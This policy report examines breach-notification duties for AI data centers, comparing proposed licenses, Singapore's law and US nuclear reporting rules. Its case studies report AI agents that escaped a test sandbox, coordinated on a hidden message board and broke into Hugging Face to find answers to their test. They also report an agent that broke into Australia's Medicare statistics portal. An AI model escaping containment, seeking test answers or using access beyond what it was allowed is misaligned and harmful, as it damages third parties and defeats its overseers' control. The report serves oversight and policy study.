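# Mandatory notification of security breaches at licensed AI compute facilities

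## What is a compute facility license, and what is a duty to notify for?

A compute facility license would be a government permission to run a large data center for artificial intelligence, on conditions the government can enforce. One condition could be a duty to notify, which would require the operator (the company that runs the facility and holds the license) to report certain security events to a named recipient before a deadline. A security event is any occurrence that bears on security, including a failed attack or a newly discovered weakness. A breach is a security event in which someone defeated a protection. Governments already impose reporting duties on nuclear plants, critical infrastructure and publicly listed companies. Facility licenses for AI data centers exist mainly in proposals, though Singapore passed something close to one in October 2026.

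### What a frontier AI data center holds

The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes data centers as facilities that house computing machines and related hardware for processing, storing and transmitting data. An AI data center differs from others in its number of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check compliance with AI rules, calls a data center large-scale when it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips. AI data centers also contain storage, fast networking, cooling, power equipment and the control systems that manage all of it.

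The most valuable asset in a compute facility may be its model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and a trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists weights, proprietary algorithms and training data among the assets that make these facilities a distinct class of infrastructure, and identifies capable nation states and sophisticated insiders as likely attackers. Unauthorized copying of such data out of a facility or network is usually called exfiltration.

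Some attackers would want to tamper with a model rather than copy it. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of intruders who plant vulnerabilities in a model or bias its outputs. Doing that to the model customers use requires the ability to change files as well as read them, so it is a different break-in from theft. Other attackers may want to stop the machines. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats continuity of compute as a national security priority because US government and defense systems increasingly depend on AI that runs in these buildings.

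Who would notice an attack depends on who owns and runs each part of the facility. A developer may own the building, run the servers and train its own models there. Alternatively, one company may own the building and its power supply, a cloud provider may own the servers, and an AI developer may rent computing capacity as a tenant. In that case, the building owner employs the security guards and the cloud provider holds the network logs, but perhaps only the tenant can tell whether a stolen file was a valuable model or an email backup. If one of the three companies holds the license, it does not automatically know what the other two know.

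### What a license adds to a reporting law

An ordinary reporting law, such as the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), applies to whoever fits its definitions. The agency may not learn that a company is covered until the company files a report, and may never learn if it doesn't. Under a licensing law, running the facility without a license is unlawful, so the company has to come forward before anything has gone wrong. The government then has a list of facilities with a responsible person at each, can make inspection a condition of the license, and can suspend the license. In CNA's *Tan Kiat How on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), Singapore's government presents its licenses as tools that make the regulator an effective gatekeeper.

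A legislature can have facilities listed and inspected without licensing them. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in the US House in late October 2026, would have the federal energy statistics agency collect and publish data on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them. Companies that withheld the data could face fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Senator Bernie Sanders' March 2026 bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers would go further by giving the Energy Department inspection and subpoena powers to verify its data on each facility (congress.wiki, 2026). A license adds a permission that the government can withhold, narrow or take back.

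That power is strong but clumsy. If hospitals or defense agencies depend on a data center, shutting it down over a late report would disrupt their work just as an attacker might. A regulator would more plausibly use the license to add conditions after a breach, such as an outside audit or a limit on which models the facility may store. In Singapore, for example, companies compete for scarce data center capacity by making promises about energy and economic benefits. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, from the country's digital ministry, explains that the new law lets the government enforce those promises as license conditions. A promise to report breaches could be enforced in the same way.

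### The legal position in December 2026

No country appears to have a license in force specifically for AI compute facilities. The closest is in Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which Parliament passed on October 7, 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) describes two licenses. One concerns energy efficiency and starts at 3 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The other, the foundational digital infrastructure license, concerns security and resilience and starts at 10 megawatts. Its holders will have to protect their services physically and digitally, plan for disasters, and notify the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) of "prescribed" cybersecurity incidents and service disruptions. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers cross a threshold for this second license.

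Ten megawatts is a sensible threshold for catching AI facilities, whether or not anyone chose it for that. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the 2022 model that policy papers often use as a unit, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power roughly 8,000 such chips. But the law does not single out AI. Its scope also depends mostly on what "prescribed" means, and at the time of the vote officials were still working out the details for later legislation and codes of practice. Until they finish, nobody can say whether copied weights would count if no service went down. Southeast Asia Infrastructure describes the draft's 10-megawatt test as applying to commercial data centers, with a separate revenue test for cloud providers, so the license may not cover a developer that built a facility only for its own models.

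The United States has no facility license, but related bills are pending. One bill in Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package would make developers give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The other bill would make data centers of 25 megawatts or more disclose their electricity and water use, but not their security incidents. A House bill, the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, would require a strategy for defending data centers. CongressDocket's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) shows no action on it since its referral to committee in May.

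Other American efforts concern companies or models instead of buildings. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to have a charter from a new federal department. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for frontier models is voluntary in name only. A developer could hold either kind of approval while renting capacity in a building that no regulator has visited.

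Advocates and researchers have proposed licensing compute facilities. The advocacy group ControlAI wants a "compute license" for cloud providers and data centers with capacity above 10^17 operations per second. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require license holders to track their hardware and check who their customers are, under a regulator that also sets security standards. The proposal contains no duty to report incidents. Its threshold is low enough that many universities would need a license, since one H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at a common precision and about a hundred would reach the limit. A US Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024), defined a covered data center by a capacity a thousand times greater. Depending on the threshold, a duty to notify tied to the license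 could cover a few dozen sites or thousands.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow AI chips only in facilities that meet monitoring and security requirements. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their owners fitted seals and other safeguards that resist or reveal tampering. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of monitored sites. An inspector can use such seals to detect that somebody moved a chip, but would still need other monitoring or a report from the operator to learn that somebody copied a file.

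*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes staged requirements that are looser than a license. Companies would tell the government how they protect model weights from theft, and later also which large data centers and training runs they have, with audits and possible sanctions. Describing these defenses to a regulator is useful, but it is different from reporting that they failed. ControlAI's proposal and the draft treaty both aim mainly to prevent unapproved AI development, which probably explains why they cover breach reporting so briefly.

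### Four purposes of notification

A duty to notify can serve at least four purposes: getting help during an attack, warning others, letting the regulator check the license conditions, and learning from patterns across many events. Lawmakers do not always distinguish these purposes. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann (2026), Singapore's reporting rules aim to improve "regulatory visibility" of incidents and disruptions, which could cover the last two purposes and perhaps the first. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) is more explicit. It lists a public database to which companies could voluntarily submit AI security incidents, with a mechanism for finding their causes, and a separate pilot program for sharing threat information with companies in the AI supply chain.

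A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. At two in the morning, an operator's staff find that an intruder has used a maintenance account to reach the servers where a tenant stores its model weights. A large data transfer out of the facility is still running. The intruder got in through a flaw in remote-management software that a dozen other facilities also use. The times below are illustrative and do not come from any existing law.

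| Purpose | Best recipient | Speed | Useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting help | Government incident responders | Within the hour, by phone | Which systems, what is happening now, whom to call back; guesses are welcome |
| Warning others | Operators that use the same software, through an intermediary | Hours to a day | The software version and the traces to look for; no facility or tenant name |
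| Checking the license | The licensing regulator | First notice in a day, full account in weeks | Whether the required protections were in place, who knew what and when |
| Learning from patterns | Analysts who see reports from every facility | Months | Cause and consequence in standard categories, with names removed |

No single form serves all four purposes well. A phone call made at two in the morning will contain mistakes. If the regulator can later use those mistakes as evidence against the operator, lawyers will want to review the script first, which will delay the call by hours. One remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that protects those who report from some of the legal consequences of what they report. The details that make a warning useful to other operators may also identify the victim. Many industries route such warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a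 body that passes threat warnings among its members.

Which events an operator should report also depends on the purpose of the duty. A legal duty needs a reporting threshold, the test for which events an operator must report, and a clock trigger, the moment from which the deadline runs. If the staff had blocked the account before the intruder reached anything, the event would have been a near miss, meaning it could have become a breach but did not. Nobody would need rescuing, but the flaw would be just as dangerous to the dozen other facilities, and analysts would learn nearly as much from the near miss as from a breach.

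Where Singapore's two sets of reporting rules overlap, Lee writes, IMDA will be the main point of contact and will pass information to the country's Cyber Security Agency. A company in the middle of an emergency therefore doesn't have to file twice. IMDA also issues the licenses, so the licensing body is the first to learn of a breach. This works well enough for checking license conditions, but it is less obviously good when a company needs to ask frankly for help.

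### Notification and public disclosure

All four of these reports can stay confidential. Public disclosure instead serves investors, customers, neighbors and voters, who may want to know whether a company is careful or whether the regulator does its job. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers makes a similar distinction. According to its findings, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after its release, while public-facing information increases transparency.

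A published description of a data center's weakness is useful to attackers until someone repairs the weakness. Even plain facts about a facility can help them. King & Spalding note that under Warner's disclosure bill, federal agencies would publish annual data that include backup generation at large data centers. Residents have good reasons to want this information, but a saboteur might want it too. If every notification stays in a regulator's files, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator acts on reports or merely collects them. Notifying only customers is an option between publication and secrecy, and Singapore's government has said that it may later require operators to tell users about disruptions.

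### Why an operator might stay silent

Companies can do all this voluntarily, and sometimes do, but the operator pays for the report while others get most of the benefit. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that reporting the invented break-in costs the operator $5 million in legal fees, staff time and a lost tenant, and brings it help worth $1 million. Suppose also that nine other operators each face a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million to the same intrusion, and that a warning would let them close the hole. The warning is then worth 9 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $18 million, to them. Reporting produces $19 million of benefit for $5 million of cost, but the operator itself loses $4 million, so it has a financial reason not to report.

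Worse, the nine other operators are competitors. An operator that warns them spends money and hurts its own reputation to protect rivals, who may then tell its customers that they had no breach themselves. With only a handful of large operators, some sharing could survive if each expects the others to return the favor. But each does even better by receiving warnings and giving none, and the temptation to stay silent is strongest for the most embarrassing breaches.

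Split ownership makes reporting breaches even harder. The building's owner may have promised its tenant confidentiality, and the tenant may prefer that nobody hears of the theft. Warner's disclosure bill faces the same obstacle with electricity and water data, and would void contract terms that block the required disclosures. A duty to report breaches would probably need a similar clause.

A legal duty changes this calculation by penalizing concealment, but only if someone might discover it. In the example, the expected penalty has to exceed $4 million, so if the regulator would uncover one concealed breach in ten, the penalty itself has to exceed $40 million. If better inspection raised that rate to one in two, the penalty would only have to exceed $8 million.

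## What security incidents have struck AI developers and data centers, and who was told when?

Six incidents between 2022 and 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to compare when each one happened, when someone noticed it, and when the government, the victims and the public found out. In three of them, the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. The other three involved an unidentified hacker, a Google engineer and a drone attack. Only the drone attack is a clear case of harm to a data center, so the six incidents can also be used to test how much a facility license would have covered.

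### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them a prototype for internal research only. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and that 700 joined the attack.

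OpenAI's technical report of August 26 dates the intrusion to July 11–13. Hugging Face detected it without outside help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, places the detection "earlier this week", which probably means Monday, July 13. By July 16 the company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although it did not yet know who the attacker was.

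OpenAI took longer. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 an alert about odd activity in its research network led staff to stop the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. By then nine days had passed since the break-in began, but perhaps only hours since OpenAI understood what had happened.

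It is unclear when OpenAI first told a government. A White House official said on July 23 that the president's technology adviser had been briefed but did not say when, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities but also gave no date, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The earliest dated report to an authority therefore came from the victim.

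OpenAI may not have been required to report the hack to anyone. An official of California's emergency services office told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" of the state's AI law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reaches the same conclusion more tentatively and extends it to New York and Illinois. The July dates therefore mostly show what the two companies chose to do.

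The first accounts were also incomplete. On July 16 Hugging Face could not yet say whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it later reported access to five customer datasets. A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other tests, and that it was still notifying the services concerned. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what role outside parties played. None of this looks like bad faith. Waiting for a complete account would have delayed any disclosure by weeks.

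### The earlier warnings inside OpenAI

The agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems before they reached Hugging Face. The OpenAI break-in got less attention, but it comes closest to a breach at a compute facility.

According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, agents gained administrator control of the package server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The server failed late on July 4. Responders found the takeover on July 5 and took the server offline. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents got back on the internet on July 8 through a different weakness.

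The most serious damage inside OpenAI came on July 19. The monitoring alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a server cluster. OpenAI has not reported any theft of model weights.

Most reporting deadlines run from the discovery of a breach, and OpenAI's discovery could be dated to any of five days. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around May 26, 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face anything. The other possible dates are June 27, July 5, July 19 and July 20. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the people in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board in early July.

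July 5 seems the fairest date to use for the breach of OpenAI's own systems, because staff knew that day that someone or something had unauthorized administrator control of a server. A report that day would have reached a regulator six days before the Hugging Face break-in. The report might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI fixed the hole it knew about and the agents found another. But it could have shortened the confusion afterwards, because an official with both OpenAI's report about its package server and Hugging Face's evidence, which included that server's name, might have connected them before July 20.

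Notification rules in a facility license could easily have failed to cover all this. The cluster that the agents took over ran on a managed cloud service, so the license holder might well have been the cloud provider, with OpenAI as its tenant. The rules would then have covered the breach only if they required the license holder to collect reports from tenants, or applied to the tenants directly.

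### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a court to order changes and take any profits from the alleged violations.

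California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested those numbers, and the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. If the numbers are roughly right, two-thirds of the incidents were not public until the state investigated, even though OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny and had promised openness.

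OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. The objection has some merit, because a company that publishes 27 incidents gives prosecutors more to work with than one that publishes none. Competitors have probably noticed this.

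The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted the number of people misled instead, which could make the total enormous. Either way, the penalty would be a poor guide to what a late report costs. Other states are also pressing OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office has joined a coalition demanding more transparency from the company.

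### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The second case outside OpenAI affected the Australian government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research Australian spending on medicines. After failing to get the figures elsewhere, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance program, in the early hours of June 19, Canberra time. It retrieved public and non-public files. The portal is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

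Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

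Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time, 97 days after it happened, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to email the government, which then took 14 days to make it public. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29-day delay. A staffed phone line would have helped with the government's 14-day delay. According to AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), the minister in charge explained that many messages to the inbox OpenAI used are hoaxes.

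The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By October, OpenAI said the model had obtained credentials as well as internal files, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). If that is accurate, the first notice was wrong on a point that mattered to the people deciding how urgently to respond. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, listed three other government systems as potentially compromised, but Albanese said that other government services had not been compromised.

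OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day but Services Australia only after a month. One explanation is that Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the intruder, so staying silent would probably not have worked, whereas Services Australia suspected nothing. This would fit an operator's weaker incentive to report a breach that nobody else knows about. But the Medicare case also surfaced in a huge backlog of old runs, and someone may have graded it as a minor website flaw. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

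A facility license would cover the Medicare breach only under a strained reading. The agent ran in a data center, but no outsider broke through that data center's protections. To cover such breaches clearly, the license would need a condition about attacks launched from the facility as well as attacks on it.

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the FBI or the public, because the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners and they believed the person was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

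OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it decided alone whether the intruder worked for a foreign state, a question the FBI is much better placed to answer than the victim. The public learned of the theft from a newspaper about 15 months after the staff meeting. A facility license would not have helped, because the breach struck office software. Someone could learn a good deal about how a model works from such a forum without going near a data center.

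### A theft by a Google engineer, 2022–2023

US prosecutors' case against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. Ding copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. The files were in effect plans for an AI supercomputer, describing Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. In early December 2023, Google questioned Ding about some newer uploads and accepted an assurance that they were innocent. In late December it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup, and then it found the earlier copying.

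Google referred the case to law enforcement within about a week of the key discovery, but nineteen months after the theft began. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024. The public learned of the theft from the indictment that March, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. No licensing rule required Google to report the theft. It may have done so because it was a victim that wanted its property protected.

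This theft also happened at an AI company rather than inside a compute facility. License conditions would require an operator to report a theft like this only if they covered its designs and security plans wherever it keeps them, not just the building and its servers.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf, March 2026

At the start of March 2026, during Iran's attacks on Gulf states, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near an Amazon facility in Bahrain and damaged it. On March 1, Amazon reported on its public status page that "objects" had hit a data center and started a fire. About a day later, it confirmed that the objects were drones.

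Local authorities knew about the attack almost as soon as Amazon did because firefighters cut the power to the building, and customers could see that their services were down. These were general cloud facilities rather than dedicated AI sites, but a license based on size would probably cover them, and physical damage would be an obvious event to report. The report would be most useful for details that outsiders cannot see, such as whether customers' data survived and whether anyone entered the site during the evacuation.

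### What is missing from the record

All six cases are known because someone noticed them and someone then disclosed them. In July KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove that their models had never escaped. Meta and Anthropic each disclosed a breakout within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Google said that its Gemini model had got into multiple systems by guessing login credentials. A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office lists further incidents from outside testing of OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute revealed some of these incidents on August 4.

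This burst of disclosures probably reflects companies searching their old records as well as agents becoming more capable. The Medicare breach predates the attack on Hugging Face and came to light only because OpenAI went back and looked. The known delays probably understate the delays across all incidents, because they exclude breaches that nobody has found yet. An undiscovered theft from 2024, for example, would already have a longer delay than any listed here.

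In the table, discovery is when the named company or its staff recognized a breach. The Hugging Face case has two rows because the victim and OpenAI recognized the breach a week apart.

| Incident | Start to discovery | Discovery to government notice | Discovery to notice of those affected | Discovery to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, seen by Hugging Face | About 2 days | 3 days at most | Customers: no public date | About 3 days |
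| Hugging Face break-in, seen by OpenAI | 9 days | No public date; White House aware by July 23 | Same day | 1 day |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, June 2026 | 9 days, with an alert after 1 day | No public date | Software maker: 1 day | 52 days at most |
| Medicare portal | 54 days at most | 29 days or more | Same email, since the government was the victim | 43 days or more |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Unknown; staff told by April 2023 | OpenAI did not tell the FBI | Staff and board: April 2023 | About 15 months after staff were told |
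| Google engineer | About 19 months | About a week at most | Google itself was the victim | About 10 weeks |
| Gulf drone strikes | Immediate | Same day, through the fire response | Same day, through the status page | Same day; drones confirmed about a day later |

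## How do nuclear plants report security events?

American nuclear plants already operate under the kind of arrangement that a compute facility license would create. A company holds a federal license for a particular site, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect the site, and the company must report security events there. The main reporting rule is section 73.1200 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1200). It covers physical events such as break-ins and sabotage, and sets shorter deadlines for more serious ones. A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.77, covers cyberattacks, but by June 2026 no plant had ever made a notification under it.

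### The four deadlines

Operators report security events by phoning the NRC's operations center, which is open day and night. The table's deadlines come from eCFR's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023), in the government's online edition of its regulations. The examples come from the NRC's *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024), a guide to what its staff will accept. The "protected area" is the guarded zone that holds the reactor.

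| Deadline | What the operator must report | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An actual or imminent attack, or an official warning of one within 12 hours | A bomb explodes at the plant; kidnappers seize an employee's family to force the employee to help them |
| 1 hour | Actual, attempted or threatened theft of nuclear material or significant damage to a reactor; tampering that interrupts its operation | Someone phones in a bomb threat; the security systems lose all power |
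| 4 hours | An actual or attempted intrusion into the protected area; smuggled weapons or explosives; a newly found weakness that could defeat the plant's defense plan | Staff find forged badges; the guards go on strike |
| 8 hours | A weakness that could let an intruder in, if the operator did not put a substitute protection in place in time | The perimeter alarms fail and nobody covers for them; staff are careless with keys or passwords |

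A 15-minute report is very short. The caller gives the plant's name, the type of attack, and whether it is imminent, in progress or over. Calling the police and starting the plant's own defense take priority, even if that makes the call to the NRC late. The NRC may then ask the operator to keep someone who knows the plant on an open phone line.

The 15-minute deadline, the shortest in the system, exists mainly to warn others. The NRC explains that an attack on one plant may be the first of several, so it wants to alert the Department of Homeland Security and other plants while they still have time to tighten security. The plant under attack gets help from the local police, whom the operator has already called, rather than from the NRC.

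Whether an operator must report a weakness to the NRC within 8 hours depends on how it responds. If the alarm on one stretch of fence fails, for example, and the operator posts a guard there within the time its security plan allows, it only has to record the failure in an internal log. If the guard arrives late, the operator has to call the NRC. This gives operators a reason to respond quickly, and the NRC doesn't get a call about every failed sensor. But it also gives operators a reason to record a late guard as on time, so the rule works only if inspectors check the records.

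### Starting the clock, and taking a report back

The deadlines run from the "time of discovery", which is when a "cognizant individual" notices the event or hears of it. A cognizant individual is anyone whose position, experience or training should let them understand that the event harms security. The test depends partly on what that person should understand, so an operator could not easily argue that a deadline never began because a trained supervisor misread an alarm.

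The definition of discovery allows some delay, however. The NRC expects most operators to designate a supervisor or manager as the cognizant individual, and accepts that formal discovery may come later than the first sighting. If a guard's report takes three hours to reach a manager, the deadline could fall three hours later. The NRC recommends that operators name the responsible people in their written procedures, which at least makes it harder to choose someone after the event whose discovery time gives the operator a later deadline.

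Once the reporting period has begun, investigating an event doesn't extend the deadline. An operator that still doesn't know whether an event is reportable should call anyway and retract the report later if it proves unnecessary. The NRC doesn't expect operators to judge whether a bomb threat is credible before calling, because they may lack the means to do so. To retract a report, the operator phones the same operations center, identifies the report and explains why it is no longer valid. If the operator has already filed a written report, it must also file a revised one that documents the retraction, so the NRC keeps a record of the false alarm.

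For some events, such as tampering with equipment, the operator may also decide whether anyone meant harm. If a technician turned the wrong valve by mistake, the operator records the event in the log. If the operator cannot determine intent before the deadline, it has to call.

Within 60 days of most calls, the operator must send a written report that covers the cause, any human error, similar earlier events and the repairs. The report must say when the event happened and when the operator discovered it, so that a regulator can measure how long events go unnoticed. Outsiders can only estimate this for several of the incidents at OpenAI. If the operator hasn't found the cause after 60 days, it files what it knows and promises a supplement. It must also phone in any significant new information as it emerges.

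Operators record less serious events in an internal log within 24 hours. These include security weaknesses that the operator compensated for in time and finds of more than five stray rounds of live ammunition. The log is the system's main record of near misses, but it stays at the plant, where NRC inspectors can read it. Its stated purpose is to help each operator track its own problems. If the same lock fails at six plants and each operator compensates promptly, someone has to compare all six logs to notice the pattern.

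### Suspicious activity

Plants must also report suspicious activity that has not breached security. Examples include a stranger watching the plant from a public road, a drone hovering nearby, and someone asking a contractor about security arrangements. The operator has four hours from discovering the activity to decide whether it is suspicious and report it. It calls the local police first, then the local FBI office, then the NRC, and finally the local air traffic control tower if an aircraft is involved.

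Plant operators must set up their FBI contact in advance and include their police and FBI contacts in their procedures. Australian officials would probably have read OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sooner if they had agreed on a contact with the company beforehand.

These reports were voluntary when the NRC began asking for them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and plants differed in what they reported and how quickly. The agency made them mandatory in 2023. It explained in the final rule that attackers tend to gather intelligence and watch a site before they strike, and that police have the best chance of stopping them at that stage (NRC, 2023).

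The NRC also promised not to dispute an operator's judgment about whether something was suspicious, and said its inspectors would look at procedures, training and contacts instead. That is probably fair, because reasonable people will disagree about whether a man with a camera is suspicious. But it gives the NRC little basis for acting against an operator that follows its procedures and never finds anything suspicious.

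### Why the NRC gave up a single one-hour deadline

The NRC's first guide to reporting security events, in 1981, described phone calls due within one hour or 24 hours, depending on the event. In 1987 the agency moved more events into the one-hour group and replaced the 24-hour call with a log entry. After that, every physical security event that still required a call had a one-hour deadline, whether it was an armed assault or an attempt to sneak in a banned item.

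After the September 11 attacks, the NRC asked plants to report hostile action within 15 minutes, but this guidance was voluntary. The NRC proposed binding changes in 2006 and 2011, finished them in March 2023, and gave operators until January 8, 2024 to comply. The changes took more than 22 years to become binding, partly because the NRC had attached them to a complicated rule about machine guns for plant guards.

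The NRC argued that a uniform one-hour deadline might not reflect how serious an event was. One hour is too slow if other plants may be attacked next, but a design flaw in a gate doesn't need to be reported that quickly. The new deadlines gave operators more time in most cases. The agency estimated the net cost of the entire 2023 rule, including the weapons provisions, at roughly $3 million for itself and the industry. It didn't put a dollar value on the benefits, because that would have required estimates of how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. The case for graded deadlines is sensible, but it rests on reasoning rather than on evidence that plants became safer.

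### The cyber rule that nobody used

The NRC split its cyber reporting requirements from the larger rule in 2013 and finished them in November 2015. eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* sets out three deadlines:

- One hour after discovering a cyberattack that harmed the plant's safety, security or emergency functions.
- Four hours after discovering an attack that could have harmed them, or a suspected attack by someone with access to the protected systems. The same deadline applies after the operator tells another government agency about certain cyber events.
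- Eight hours after receiving information that someone may be gathering intelligence for a cyberattack or planning one.

Operators must also record weaknesses in their cyber defenses within 24 hours and send written reports within 60 days of the more serious notifications. They may retract reports. As written, this rule is better than many newer ones because it covers near misses, insiders and reconnaissance, and sets short deadlines.

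By June 2026, however, no operator had made a notification under the rule, as the NRC (2026) acknowledged when proposing to rewrite it. Operators had instead reported cyber incidents through two older channels, using the safety rules (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) for those that affected reactor safety and 73.1200 for those that affected security.

The cyber rule excuses operators from filing a second report when the safety rules already cover an event, although it asks them to mention which cyber criteria apply. The absence of notifications under the cyber rule therefore doesn't show that plants suffered no cyberattacks or that operators hid them. The NRC did not publish a count of the cyber incidents reported through the other channels.

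The older channels suit attacks that did damage better than attacks that failed or were still being planned, so the lack of reports about the latter is more suspicious. Perhaps there was little to report, because the rule covers only systems that matter for safety, security or emergencies, and plants keep many of those off the internet. Operators may also have treated some warnings as ordinary suspicious activity. Still, zero reports of suspected insider attacks or signs of planning in ten years seems low for more than 90 reactors, and some operators probably read the thresholds narrowly.

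The episode shows most clearly that staff with two overlapping forms will use the one they know. Anyone who measured the cyber threat to nuclear plants by counting notifications under 73.77 would have concluded that there was none.

### The 2026 proposal

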